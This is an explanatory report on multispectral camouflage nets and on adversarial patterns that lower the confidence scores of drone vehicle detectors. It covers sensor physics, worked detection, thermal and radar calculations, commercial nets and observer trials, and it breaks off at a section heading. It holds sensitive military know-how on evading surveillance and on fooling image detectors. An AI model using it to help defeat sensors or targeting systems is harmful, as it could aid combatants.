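# Multispectral Camouflage Nets and Adversarial Patterns Against Vehicle Detectors on Drones

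## How drones find vehicles and what camouflage must defeat

Armies have long draped nets over tanks, guns and trucks to make them harder for an enemy to find from the air. A multispectral net makes a vehicle stand out less to several kinds of sensor at once, usually in visible light, infrared and radar. More recently, researchers have worked on adversarial patterns, which are designs computed to make a neural network err. These can cause image-recognition software to miss a vehicle that a person can plainly see. Whether a net or a pattern works depends on what the drone carries, how high it flies, and whether a person or a program examines the picture.

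### The sensors and what they record

Each sensor records a band, or range of wavelengths, and a vehicle's signature is whatever makes it stand out from its background to that sensor. Most sensors are passive, meaning they collect light or heat while emitting nothing, so a crew on the ground gets no warning.

A colour camera records the visible light that a vehicle and its surroundings reflect. The US Army field manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010) ranks visual sensors as the most plentiful and reliable that an enemy has. Near-infrared sensors also record reflected light, at wavelengths just beyond red. Living leaves reflect these wavelengths in a characteristic way, which a green paint may not match even if it looks the same to the eye. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the manual therefore recommends conifer branches over broadleaf ones as cover,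 since they keep their chlorophyll response longer after cutting. Some drone cameras can work in this band at night. The retailer Buzzflyer describes one that removes its infrared filter and switches on a near-infrared lamp.

A thermal camera records heat radiation, most of it emitted by the objects in view. DJI specifies that the thermal camera in its H30T drone payload covers a band of 8–14 µm, with a noise level equivalent to 0.05 °C or less. The camera converts the radiation it receives into an apparent temperature. This can differ from the true temperature because surfaces vary in emissivity, the fraction of heat radiation they emit compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Metal equipment generally heats up and cools down faster than the surrounding ground, so the contrast between them changes over the day even when the engine is off.

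Imaging radar sends out radio waves and builds a picture from the echoes, which metal returns strongly. A small antenna gives a sharp picture only if the drone combines echoes from many points along its flight path, which is called synthetic aperture radar. Fraunhofer FHR's *Imaging Radar* describes an experimental radar weighing under 5 kg that flies on a multicopter at 30 to 70 m. It resolves details down to 2.5 cm, enough to show tyre tracks in grass. The trade outlet NextGen Defense reports on a drone radar for Ukrainian forces with a resolution of 1.2 m from up to 10 km away. At that resolution, a 6 m truck would be about five resolution cells long. Radar works through fog, smoke and darkness, and the US Army manual warns that it can also pass through light foliage that completely hides a vehicle from the eye.

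A drone with two of these sensors can detect a vehicle in one band even when camouflage hides it in the other. Green paint, for example, does not hide the heat of a warm engine. According to the manual, very few materials or techniques in 2010 gave complete protection across the bands.

### How much of a vehicle reaches the image

The ground sample distance is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down it follows from similar triangles:

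ground sample distance = pixel pitch × altitude ÷ focal length

Pixel pitch is the spacing of the pixels on the sensor chip. With a 12 µm pitch and a 25 mm lens, close to the DJI thermal camera's 12 µm and 24 mm, one pixel covers 0.000012 × 100 ÷ 0.025 = 0.048 m, or 4.8 cm, from an altitude of 100 m. From 1,000 m it covers 48 cm. A 6 m truck therefore spans 125 pixels from 100 m and about 12 from 1,000 m.

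The lower a drone flies, the less ground its camera covers. An image 1,280 pixels wide covers a strip 61 m across from an altitude of 100 m and 614 m across from 1,000 m. A drone searching a large area therefore gets few pixels per vehicle and has to descend or zoom in for a closer look.

Military engineers distinguish several tasks an observer might perform with those pixels. Detection means noticing that something of military interest is there, recognition means telling a truck from a tank, and identification means naming the type. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how many pairs of light and dark bars an observer must resolve across a target to have an even chance of succeeding at each task. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the results as 1.0 pair for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4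 for identification. A pair takes at least two pixels, so the trade site Defense Advancement converts these figures to 2, 8 and 12.8 pixels.

The truck at 1,000 m comes close to the figure for identification when measured along its length. But the criteria apply to a target's critical dimension, as the camera maker Leonardo DRS points out, and by convention that is usually the shorter one. The truck's 2.5 m width spans five pixels, which is enough for detection but too few for recognition. ACQUIRE, a model from 1990, uses both dimensions. The geometric mean of the truck's length and width is 3.9 m, which spans eight pixels, or four bar pairs. That is above ACQUIRE's figure for recognition (3.0) and below its figure for identification (6.0). The two rules give different results for the same truck, and neither gives a sharp limit.

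The scene and the observer matter too. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which a 50% chance of detection required 0.5 bar pairs in low-clutter scenes and 2.5 in high-clutter ones. In a 1969 study of symbol recognition, individual performance ranged from 50% to 97%.

### From image to detection

A learned detector is a neural network, trained on labelled images, that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. The software first fits each frame to the network's input size. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran detectors on footage of real military vehicles with an input of 640 × 640 pixels. Shrinking a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 640 would reduce the truck from 12 pixels to six. Cutting large images into tiles avoids this loss, and Adhikari,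 den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, used tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

The network then computes features layer by layer. Each feature is a number for how strongly a visual pattern is present at a given place in the image. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels. The network learns these features in training, and they can include coincidental patterns that a person would consider irrelevant.

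The network predicts boxes from the features. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025) explains how YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, does this. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts several candidate boxes for each cell, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program discards every box that scores below a threshold the user chooses. Several boxes often remain around one truck, so another step keeps the highest-scoring box and removes others that overlap it too much. Some newer designs, including YOLOv10 and the DETR family, learn to produce one box per object and skip that step.

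YOLO processes the whole image at once, so a vehicle's surroundings can also affect its score. Its size affects the score too. The same 2025 study pasted a person in a grey camouflage suit into photographs at various distances, and the score fell as the figure shrank. The score was 80% when the figure was about 60 pixels in size in a bush and desert scene, and about 40 pixels in an urban one.

### Counting what a detector misses

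An invented example with four trucks and a shed shows how the usual measures work. The detection threshold is 0.4, and a pattern halves each truck's score.

| Object | Score without the pattern | Score with the pattern on the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Truck B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Shed | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Truck C | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Truck D | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Without the pattern, the detector reports trucks A, B and C but misses truck D, so the miss rate, the share of vehicles present that it fails to report, is 25%. It also reports the shed, a false alarm, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 75%. With the pattern, it misses truck C as well, and the miss rate rises to 50%. The attack success rate is the share of vehicles found without the pattern that the detector misses with it. Here that is one of three, or 33%.

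Every truck's score fell by half, but the detector still reports two of the three trucks it reported before. It misses a vehicle only if the score drops below the threshold, which the user can change. At a threshold of 0.1, it would report all four trucks with the pattern on, though in practice a threshold that low causes many more false alarms.

Adhikari and colleagues report such scores for aircraft in aerial and satellite images. They added the patches digitally, so their results come from simulation. In one image, jets with random-noise patches still scored between 0.45 and 0.78, except for one at 0.23, which the detector missed at a threshold of 0.4. With adversarial patches, the scores were 0.01 to 0.04, except for one of 0.14. Lowering the threshold enough to detect these jets is unlikely to be practical.

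The noise patches were a size-matched control, since covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect. The researchers compared the two kinds of patch using average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold. In its simplest form, it is the mean of the precision values at each vehicle found, going down the list of scores. For the trucks without the pattern, this gives (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5) ÷ 4, or 89%. With the pattern, the shed outranks every truck and average precision falls to 68%. In the aircraft test, average precision without a patch was 100% by construction. A patch one fifth as wide and as high as the aircraft's box lowered it to about 53% with plain noise and to 6% with the adversarial pattern, so covering alone caused roughly half of the loss. With a patch half that width and height, the figures were 94% and 38%, so the pattern caused nearly all of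 the loss.

Average precision also needs a rule for when a box is correct. The common rule divides the area that the reported and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts the box as correct if the result is at least 50%. A stricter version averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%. On the stricter version, none of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested scored above 10% for small objects (less than 32 × 32 pixels) seen from the air. The scores were low partly because the team used publicly available models and civilian training data, and because some boxes left out a gun barrel, which hardly matters to a drone crew. Still, the truck at 1,000 m covers about 12 × 5 pixels, so a detector may well miss it even without camouflage. A camouflage trial therefore has to include the same vehicles uncovered.

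### Reducing contrast or disturbing features

The older strategy is to reduce the contrast between vehicle and background, so that the picture contains less to find. Nets do this with materials that imitate the background's colours, limit the heat signature and scatter radar waves. For thermal cameras, Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce a 2004 formula for the number of bar pairs that gives an even chance of detecting a camouflaged target in moderate clutter:

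N₅₀ = 6 ÷ ΔT² + 0.75

ΔT, in degrees, combines the difference between the average temperatures of target and background with the spread of temperatures across the target, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. At a ΔT of 4 degrees, an observer needs about 1.1 bar pairs. At 1 degree, the observer needs 6.75, so a drone with the same camera would have to fly at a sixth of the altitude for the same chance of success. These figures are model predictions and don't measure what a given net achieves. Matching the average temperature is insufficient because a hot exhaust on an otherwise well-matched vehicle keeps ΔT high.

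An adversarial pattern may leave the contrast as it is, or even increase it. Its designers adjust it by computer until it disrupts the features a network relies on and lowers the score. Because the pattern can be small, it is attractive for objects too large to cover with a net. The two strategies can conflict. When Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colourful, and so harder for people to notice, average precision fell only to 77%, compared with 38% for the colourful version.

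Against a pilot watching live video, only contrast reduction helps. A garish pattern may even attract attention.

Software that cues a person is a more promising target for an adversarial pattern. In the system Adhikari and colleagues describe, a detector sorts the footage and an operator confirms or rejects what it reports, so the operator never sees a vehicle that the detector misses. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that its Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per detection. That would imply a miss rate of 30%, though the ministry does not explain how it counted. Software also cues attack-drone pilots on their screens. According to benborges.xyz (2025), strike videos analysed by the German newspaper Bild show potential targets in green boxes and a red marking once the operator approves an attack. These pilots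 still see the video, so a pattern that removes the box does not hide the vehicle from them.

Some drones also have software that steers the final approach, over the last several hundred metres according to Litnarovych (2026). Often a person has already chosen the target and the software only keeps the drone on it, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Such software may work without classifying the object, so a pattern aimed at vehicle detectors could have little effect. The vehicle also grows quickly in the image as the drone approaches. With the camera in the worked example, a 6 m truck spans 42 pixels from 300 m and 125 from 100 m, and a pattern would have to work across that whole range.

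Other drones choose the target themselves. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes Russian drones that an operator programs to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks the final target from types it has learned. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in Russia's V2U drone. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukrainian operators fly some mid-range drones to a target area, where onboard systems take over. An adversarial pattern has its best chance when no person is checking the picture and able to correct a missed detection. The pattern may still have to defeat more than a colour image. Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, reports that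 the network on these Ukrainian drones compares an object's geometry, surface and engine heat to tell real equipment from decoys. A pattern only in visible colours would leave the engine heat unchanged.

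## How multispectral nets reduce visible, thermal and radar signatures

A multispectral net has to roughly match the surrounding vegetation in the light it reflects, the heat it radiates and the strength of its radar echo. A single fabric rarely does all three well, because a material that improves concealment in one band often worsens it in another.

### Visible and near-infrared light

Observers pick out vehicles by their colour and by their flat, shiny panels and straight edges, which are uncommon in a forest or a field and harder to disguise than colour. Net makers therefore use matt fabric and cut or fold it into small flaps, which cast shadows on one another much as leaves do. When soldiers hang the net on poles, its sloping sides make the vehicle's box shape look like a low mound. Saab's *We've got you covered* describes the Swedish company's static net, ULCAS, as non-glossy with a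 three-dimensional surface.

From far away, large coloured patches break up an outline, while small ones merge into their average colour. A Saab employee said that nobody can make out the block pattern on the company's nets at about 20 m (Barton, 2026, *Saab launches Barracuda camouflage poncho*). Beyond that distance, the average colour has to match the background, at least until a camera zooms in enough to show the pattern.

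Near-infrared reflectance is harder to match than visible color because people cannot check the result by eye. Leaves look green because chlorophyll absorbs most red and blue light. At about 680 nm this absorption starts to drop, and the leaf's reflectance rises steeply to a plateau between about 800 and 1,300 nm. An ordinary green dye may lack this rise, which makes the net look dark against bright foliage in a near-infrared image.

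In *Spectral properties of multilayered oak leaves and a camouflage net*, Mikkelsen and Selj (2021) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared fresh oak leaves with a generic, single-coloured net at wavelengths from 250 to 2,500 nm. The net reflected less light than the leaves at most wavelengths and lacked their sharp rise in reflectance above 700 nm. At 900 nm, a single oak leaf over a black background reflected 46% of the light, but a stack of eight reflected 78%, because light that passes through the top leaf can bounce back from those below. A dye that copied one leaf would therefore look too dark against a dense canopy.

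At longer wavelengths, the water in leaves absorbs light, most strongly around 1,450 and 1,940 nm. Between 800 and 2,200 nm, the leaves' reflectance fell overall while the net's rose slightly, so a net that matched the leaves at one end of this range would not match them at the other. Military standards may cover only part of this range. A US paint specification that eMilSpec reproduces sets the reflectance of camouflage colours from 400 to 900 nm, so a paint could meet it and still stand out to a shortwave infrared camera.

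### Heat radiation

A surface in a thermal image sends the camera both the radiation it emits and the radiation it reflects from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, summed over all wavelengths, the total is approximately

radiation ≈ εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_env⁴

Here ε is the surface's emissivity, T is its true temperature in kelvin, T_env is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The apparent temperature is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same total.

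Suppose a net has a temperature of 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.5, and lies under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K (−23 °C). The constant σ cancels out:

apparent temperature = (0.5 × 300⁴ + 0.5 × 250⁴)^¼ ≈ 278 K

The net looks as if it were at about 278 K. Under the same sky, ground at 290 K with an emissivity of 0.95 would appear to be at about 288 K. Although the net is 10 degrees warmer than the ground, it looks 10 degrees colder, and a cold patch is as conspicuous as a warm one. By the 2004 formula in the previous section, an observer would need only about 0.8 bar pairs across the target for a 50% chance of detecting it.

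An emissivity of about 0.72 would have matched the ground in this example. But if cloud moves in and the sky radiates like a surface at 280 K, a net with that emissivity looks 5 degrees warmer than the ground, while the original net comes within 1 degree of it. Because no fixed emissivity suits every sky, designers can vary it across the net so that at least some patches resemble parts of the background. Barton reports that, according to Saab, the squares on its nets differ in thermal as well as visual signature.

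The formula adds up radiation at all wavelengths, but a thermal camera records only one band, often 8–14 µm. A clear, dry atmosphere emits little in much of that band, so the sky can look far colder than 250 K to the camera, which makes a reflective net look colder too. Emissivity also varies with wavelength. The fabric's angle matters because a horizontal roof reflects the sky, while a vertical side reflects about as much ground as sky. The calculation therefore indicates the direction of the effect but cannot predict a camera reading.

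The net also has to mask heat from the vehicle. Fabric lying on a hot engine cover soon reaches nearly the same temperature, so installers leave an air gap. Insulation slows the heat crossing the gap, and air moving through the gap carries heat away, keeping the fabric close to air temperature. A running engine needs cooling, so the vehicle can't be sealed in thick insulation for long. Holes in the net let the warm air out, but they also let heat radiation through.

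*A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability*, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, reports that three multispectral nets transmitted between 11.7% and 21.8% of thermal infrared radiation. Suppose a net blends with ground at 290 K until the metal directly beneath it heats up from 290 to 330 K (57 °C). Calculated over all wavelengths, the transmitted radiation would raise the apparent temperature by about 6 degrees for the best of the three nets and 10 degrees for the worst. The net's own warming would add to this. In the solar heating test, all three nets warmed by about 8 °C.

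Buyers may not know how well a net masks heat. According to *Laboratory Studies of Infrared Radiation Transmission of Camouflage Net Materials*, suppliers often deliver nets without specifying this.

A single thermal photograph is weak evidence of a net's quality because the contrast with the background changes with the weather and time of day. Selj and Heinrich (2018), in *A field-based method for evaluating thermal properties of static and mobile camouflage*, therefore propose recording nets and vehicle coverings outdoors every ten minutes for ten days or more, then averaging the contrast separately for day, night and the transitions between them. An older Dutch measure, from Jacobs (1995) in *Experimental evaluation of thermal camouflage effectiveness*, is easier to interpret. It gives the percentage of time that a material stayed within 1, 2 or 5 °C of a background element, based on five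 weeks of measurements in summer and winter.

### Radar echoes

A net can absorb some of a radar wave's energy in poorly conducting fibres or coatings, which turn it into heat. It can also scatter the wave in many directions with an uneven or patterned conducting surface, so that less returns to the antenna. Whatever passes through the net reflects off the vehicle and must cross the net again to return.

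Engineers state such losses in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. If the net removes 10 dB on the way in, a tenth of the power reaches the vehicle. If it removes another 10 dB on the way out, a hundredth of the original echo remains, a reduction of 20 dB. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on both legs of the trip. All else equal, the detection range therefore shrinks to

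0.01^¼ ≈ 0.32

or 32% of what it was. A radar that could detect the bare vehicle from 10 km would have to come within 3.2 km.

The calculation leaves out the net's own echo. If the fabric reflects just 2% as much as the bare vehicle did, the total echo is 3% instead of 1%, and the detection range is 42% of the bare vehicle's. The calculation also leaves out ground clutter, the echoes from soil, grass and trees around the vehicle. An imaging radar often has plenty of signal, but it can pick out the vehicle only if the vehicle is brighter than the clutter. Flying further away weakens both echoes together, so the fourth-power rule is of little use for predicting such a radar's detection range.

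In *Near-field SAR for signature and camouflage evaluation in realistic backgrounds*, Larsson and Jersblad (2011) measured both effects outdoors. Both worked for Saab, one of them also at Lund University, and they had funding from the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration. They mounted a 10 GHz imaging radar on a truck and aimed it at metal corner reflectors about 100 m away. They measured the reflectors bare and then under two generic nets, one that let little radar energy through and one that let most of it through. The results below are radar cross-sections, a measure of echo strength, converted from decibels to square metres.

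| Reflector | Bare | Under the low-transmission net | Under the high-transmission net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 98 m² | 6.9 m² | 49 m² |
| Medium | 10 m² | 0.45 m² | 4.6 m² |
| Small | 2.5 m² | 0.19 m² | 1.5 m² |

The low-transmission net cut the echoes by 11 to 13.5 dB over the round trip, well short of the 20 dB in the worked example. By the fourth-power rule, the 11.5 dB cut in the large reflector's echo would reduce its detection range to about 52% of the original. The high-transmission net cut the echoes by 2 to 3.4 dB.

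The ground alone returned an echo of about 0.1 m² over an area equal to that measured around each reflector. Under the better net, the small reflector's echo was about twice as strong as the ground's and could pass for a patch of rough ground, but the large reflector's was still almost 70 times as strong as the ground's. Netting that works for a vehicle with few strong reflections may therefore do little for one with many right-angled metal corners. These corners stand out more in a sharper radar image, because halving the width and length of a resolution cell cuts the clutter in it to a quarter, while a compact metal corner inside it returns as much as before.

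The orientation of the fabric can affect radar transmission as much as the choice of net. In the Belgian tests at 9 to 11 GHz, average transmission loss differed by only 2.22 dB among the three nets, but ranged from 3.3 to 14.71 dB when the researchers rotated the samples. If the radar wave loses the same amount on its way in and out through the net, those extremes would reduce detection range to 68% and 18% of its value without a net. Conducting threads that run mainly one way could produce this spread, since they would block one polarization more than the other. A decibel figure for a net is therefore of little use without the angle at which it was measured.

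In *Synthetic Aperture Radar and Signature Management of Ground Targets*, written for the Finnish Defence Research Agency, Haapamaa (2017) describes the ideal radar return as one that blends into the background clutter, so removing as much of the echo as possible is not the goal. A perfectly absorbing net in a meadow would leave a dark patch in the radar image. A strongly reflecting net hides the vehicle's shape but shows that something is there. Saab's *A perfect match for full protection* attributes this fault to competitors' products. *Camouflage Concealment and Deception (CCD) against SAR Imagery*, from India's defence innovation programme, iDEX, states that very few camouflage products work against imaging radar.

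Netting also affects the radios and radars of the people beneath it. The US Army's *TM 5-1080-250-12&P*, a manual for its net, warns crews not to place the radar-scattering version over active radar equipment. The Army Aviation and Missile Command's *ULTRALIGHTWEIGHT CAMOUFLAGE NET SYSTEM (ULCANS)* (1996) therefore also specifies a radar-transparent type, which does not protect against radar. Saab instead uses a conducting pattern as a filter, which passes selected low radio frequencies and blocks the higher ones that radars use, according to Popular Science's *Saab says it has solved a modern camouflage conundrum*. The weakness is that some imaging radars also work at low frequencies, down to the VHF band according to Haapamaa. These radars need large antennas and are a poor fit for a small drone, but a larger aircraft could carry one.

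### Conflicts between the bands

Several methods of reducing a thermal signature make the radar signature worse. Metal films hide a surface's warmth because they have low emissivity, but they also reflect radar waves strongly. Conversely, radar absorbers often contain carbon, which has a high emissivity, so a warm absorber looks warm to a thermal camera.

*Cross‐scale Material‐Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials* traces the conflict between thermal and radar camouflage to Kirchhoff's law, which makes a surface's emissivity equal to the share of radiation it absorbs. Thermal camouflage needs low emissivity, and therefore low absorption, while radar camouflage needs high absorption. But the law applies separately at each wavelength. Thermal cameras work at around 10 µm and a 10 GHz radar at 3 cm, about 3,000 times longer, so the law allows a surface to reflect thermal radiation and absorb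 radar waves, though it is difficult to find a material that does both.

Some researchers are looking for a single substance that both emits little infrared and absorbs radar waves. *Design of a Low-Infrared-Emission and Wideband-Microwave-Absorption Lightweight Metasurface* lists conductive polymers, nanomaterials and doped oxide semiconductors as candidates. Its own design takes another approach, which relies on the structure of a metasurface, a thin sheet with a repeated pattern that controls how waves reflect from it. If engineers cut a metal film into pieces a few millimetres wide, each piece is huge compared with a 10 µm infrared wave and acts like ordinary metal. The pieces are small compared with a 3 cm radar wave, and the gaps between them interrupt the current, so much of the wave can pass through to an absorber underneath.

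The average emissivity depends on how much of the area the metal covers. With an assumed emissivity of 0.1 for the metal and 0.9 for the gaps, 80% metal cover gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Varying the cover across the surface creates a pattern that only a thermal camera records. In *Bio-inspired multispectral camouflage material for microwave, infrared, and visible bands*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built and tested a sheet of this kind that is transparent, so the colour beneath it can still show. The sheet has two kinds of element that reflect radar waves out of phase with each other, which spreads the echo over many directions.

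Uniformly low emissivity would reproduce the cold patch in the worked example. *Infrared‐Microwave Compatible Stealth Transparent Metasurface With Digital Camouflage and Hybrid Absorption‐Scattering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids this by mixing areas of different emissivity, and that combines absorption with scattering against radar. That seems a better aim for a vehicle on varied ground. However, the laboratory sheet still has to become a breathable fabric that soldiers can fold, drag over an antenna and repair.

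Covering a wide range of radar frequencies is also difficult, because a simple flat absorber works best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength thick. That is 7.5 mm at 10 GHz but 7.5 cm at 1 GHz. *Ultra-Broadband Microwave Absorption and Programmable Multispectral Camouflage Enabled by Neural-Network-Driven Impedance-Gradient Metadevices* gives 2–18 GHz as the main range for radar camouflage, while the US Army wants coverage from 1 to 100 GHz for its vehicles, or wavelengths from 30 cm to 3 mm.

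Colour and heat conflict because dark fabric absorbs sunlight. A dye that imitates leaves helps the net blend into foliage and also keeps it cooler, because it strongly reflects near-infrared light, which carries much of the sun's energy.

### Static nets

The two best-documented static nets have similar names. ULCAS, the Ultra-Lightweight Camouflage Screen, is Saab's product. ULCANS, the Ultra-Lightweight Camouflage Net System, is a US Army programme whose current version, Increment I, comes from Fibrotex.

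According to Saab, ULCAS consists of a garnish layer quilted onto a backing and weighs no more than 250 g/m², so a 100 m² net would weigh up to 25 kg without poles and stakes. The company claims protection from ultraviolet to radar, including imaging radar, but gives no emissivity or decibel figures with that claim. It gives a temperature range of −20 to 80 °C for storage and use. Hot exhausts and northern winter nights can fall outside that range.

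The US Army's *Army netting modernized camo* (2018) presents ULCANS Increment I as the replacement for woodland and desert nets from the 1990s. The army gave three companies development contracts and compared their nets in sensor tests around the world, but its announcement includes no performance thresholds. GovConWire's *Army Selects Fibrotex USA for Potential $480M Camouflage System Production IDIQ* reports that Fibrotex won the production contract with a reversible net. The army has since committed about $440 million of the $480 million ceiling and can place orders until March 2028, according to HigherGov's *Ultra Lightweight Camouflage Net System (ULCANS)*. These sums show that the army values the net, but they don't measure its performance.

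Clay (2025), in *A SOLDIER-LED SOLUTION*, reports that covering a large combat vehicle with a static net takes four soldiers about 30 minutes and requires ground firm enough to hold the poles, and that many crews skip the job. Soldiers and engineering students designed brackets, at about $40 each, that bolt into existing holes on the vehicle and hold the poles. With the brackets, two soldiers can cover the vehicle in under 15 minutes, and the net can stay on when the vehicle moves to its next position.

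### Coverings for moving vehicles

A mobile system is a set of panels that crews attach closely to the vehicle's surfaces and leave in place while driving and fighting. The panels must leave hatches, sights, weapons and cooling vents clear. Compared with a net on poles, they sit closer to hot metal, have less room for an air gap and hide the vehicle's shape less well.

Saab makes the Mobile Camouflage System for vehicles and claims it gives the same multispectral protection as its static nets. According to Barton, Saab says the kit absorbs some of the heat from beneath it. Saab still recommends parking the vehicle under a static net between engagements, because the tracks remain uncovered and guns that have just fired are hard to mask.

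The US 2nd Cavalry Regiment began a field evaluation of the system on Stryker vehicles in Germany in 2022, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Army Tests Saab-Built Mobile Camouflage System on Fighting Vehicles*. In August 2026 the Netherlands signed a long-term agreement with Saab to buy the system for Dutch Fennek reconnaissance vehicles and self-propelled howitzers, as hartpunkt's *Barracuda* (2026) reports. The contract has options for further vehicle types, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Saab tecknar kamouflageavtal med Nederländerna* (2026).

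The US Army has been looking for a camouflage system for moving vehicles for years. In July 2020, Roque (2020) reported on its call for proposals, in which the army complained that crews on the move could supplement paint only with cut branches and scraps of ULCANS netting, which gave "limited (if any) visual signature suppression". *Combat vehicles need camo on the move, Army says* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the army issued a new request in August 2025 with almost the same complaint. By then it had a far better static net but still lacked an equivalent for moving vehicles.

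In the 2025 request the US Army asks for:

- lower signatures in visible light and four infrared bands, and against radar at 1–100 GHz, with imaging radar singled out at 1–40 GHz
- less heat from exhausts, engine compartments, brakes, hubs, wheels and tracks
- a broken-up shape, both to the eye and in other bands
- panels without a power supply that crews can attach or remove in minutes and without permanent changes to the vehicle
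- resistance to cold, desert heat, rain, snow, mud, sunlight and abrasion.

The first intended vehicles are the Abrams tank, the Bradley and its fire-support version, and the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle. Fibrotex was already developing a mobile system for US forces, according to Shephard's *Fibrotex develops mobile camouflage systems for US clients*. Paint is the cheaper stopgap, and Minadeo reports a budget request of $15 million to coat 389 combat vehicles against thermal detection, or about $39,000 each.

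### Where the signature remains

The exhaust is the hardest heat source to hide. At 1,000 m, each pixel of the thermal camera from the previous section covers 48 cm of ground. An outlet 20 cm square at 500 K (227 °C) would fill only 17% of one pixel, yet it would make that pixel look tens of degrees warmer than its neighbours. Engineers can mix the gas with cool air or shield the outlet from view, but covering it would block the exhaust and harm the engine. The gas also heats any fabric or ground it hits.

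Wheels, hubs and tracks heat up through friction and flexing. Fabric close to these moving parts can tear or jam. Side skirts hide part of the running gear from a drone overhead, but less of it from one approaching low from the side.

A moving vehicle raises dust that can stretch far beyond it, and no covering on the hull prevents this. Its tracks in grass or snow lead to wherever it parks, even under a well-placed net. Movement also helps radar separate the vehicle from the ground. A vehicle approaching at 10 m/s shifts the frequency of a 10 GHz echo by about 670 Hz. The covering may weaken the echo but doesn't change the shift, so a radar that filters out stationary ground may detect a vehicle that would have blended into the clutter at rest.

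Shadows also remain. With the sun 20° above the horizon, a truck 2.5 m high and 6 m long casts a shadow almost 7 m long on flat ground. The truck also casts a radar shadow, because it blocks the waves from reaching the ground behind it. At the 10° angle that Larsson and Jersblad used, this shadow would be about 14 m long. A net with gently sloping sides softens the edges of both shadows, but panels fixed to the hull leave them nearly as sharp as before.

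Rain can make a net's thermal camouflage less effective because water has a high emissivity, roughly 0.95. In the worked example, a wet film would raise the net's apparent temperature from 278 to 298 K if its true temperature stayed the same, although evaporation would cool the fabric and offset part of the change. Mud and dust can also raise the emissivity of a reflective surface, and water affects how a fabric absorbs and reflects radar waves. A tear exposes the hot metal or strong radar reflector beneath it. Larsson and Jersblad warn that loose material flapping in the wind produces false features in a radar image. Those features may blur the vehicle's shape, but they can also draw attention to it.

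## What trials and the war in Ukraine show about nets

Reflectance curves and decibel figures describe a net's material, but they don't show whether a person searching for the vehicle will find it. Researchers test that by asking observers to look for camouflaged targets outdoors or on a screen. Few published tests of this kind involve vehicles seen from a drone, so much of the public evidence on nets in use comes from the war in Ukraine, where nobody controls the conditions.

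### Testing camouflage on people

In a field trial, an observer walks along a set path towards a hidden target and stops on spotting it. A supervisor checks that the observer has spotted the right object and measures the distance. Sádecká, Racek and Jobánek (2023), in *The Theoretical Aspects of Possibilities of an Advanced Videosimulation Test*, call this the most natural method, but it takes a lot of time and people, and nobody can repeat it in exactly the same light and weather. An observer who has found a target also knows where to look next time, so each net needs new observers, and collecting 20 results for each of four nets at one location takes 80 people.

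In an invented example of how researchers use the distances, ten observers search for a vehicle under net A, and ten others search for the same vehicle under net B.

| Net | Distance at which each observer found the vehicle (m) |
|---|---|
| A | 40, 55, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95, 110, 130, 160 |
| B | 70, 90, 105, 120, 130, 150, 170, 190, 210, 240 |

Three of the ten found the vehicle under net A from 100 m or farther, so the detection probability for net A at 100 m is 30%. For net B it is 80%. Repeating the count at every distance gives each net a curve that falls as range increases. Detection probability falls to 50% at about 85 m for net A and 140 m for net B, and researchers often use this 50% range to rank camouflage.

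The widest gap between the two curves is 50 percentage points, but with ten observers per net, it could still be due to chance. By the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Sádecká and colleagues recommend for such data, two equally good nets would produce a gap at least that wide about 17% of the time. With 20 observers per net, the figure would be about 1%.

Using photographs makes it easier to test many observers. *Photosimulation Camouflage Detection Test* (2009), from the US Army research centre NSRDEC, used responses from 913 observers to calculate the range at which each of 18 camouflage patterns had a 50% chance of being detected. Patterns designed for a particular environment did best in that environment. The test covered only visible light in daytime, so it doesn't show how the patterns perform against thermal sensors or radar.

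Everyone in a photograph test sees the same scene in the same light. Researchers usually record how long an observer takes to find the target, and a single photograph represents only one distance, so the results are not directly comparable with detection distances from field trials. To connect them, Sádecká and colleagues propose filming from a drone that flies at about head height along the path of the field trial. If the drone starts 200 m from the target and moves at 1.5 m/s, a viewer who spots the target after 40 seconds has found it from 140 m. The researchers illustrate the method with invented data and use the drone only to imitate a person walking. The same approach should work for footage from a reconnaissance drone's normal height and speed, which would be a more relevant test for vehicle nets.

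Observers in all these tests know they are looking for something. A drone crew may search empty fields for hours, so a trial probably overstates how often a crew would notice the same vehicle. A single-day trial also misses changes in the weather. Selj and Heinrich captured these changes in ten days of thermal recordings, but did not use observers.

### A Czech field trial

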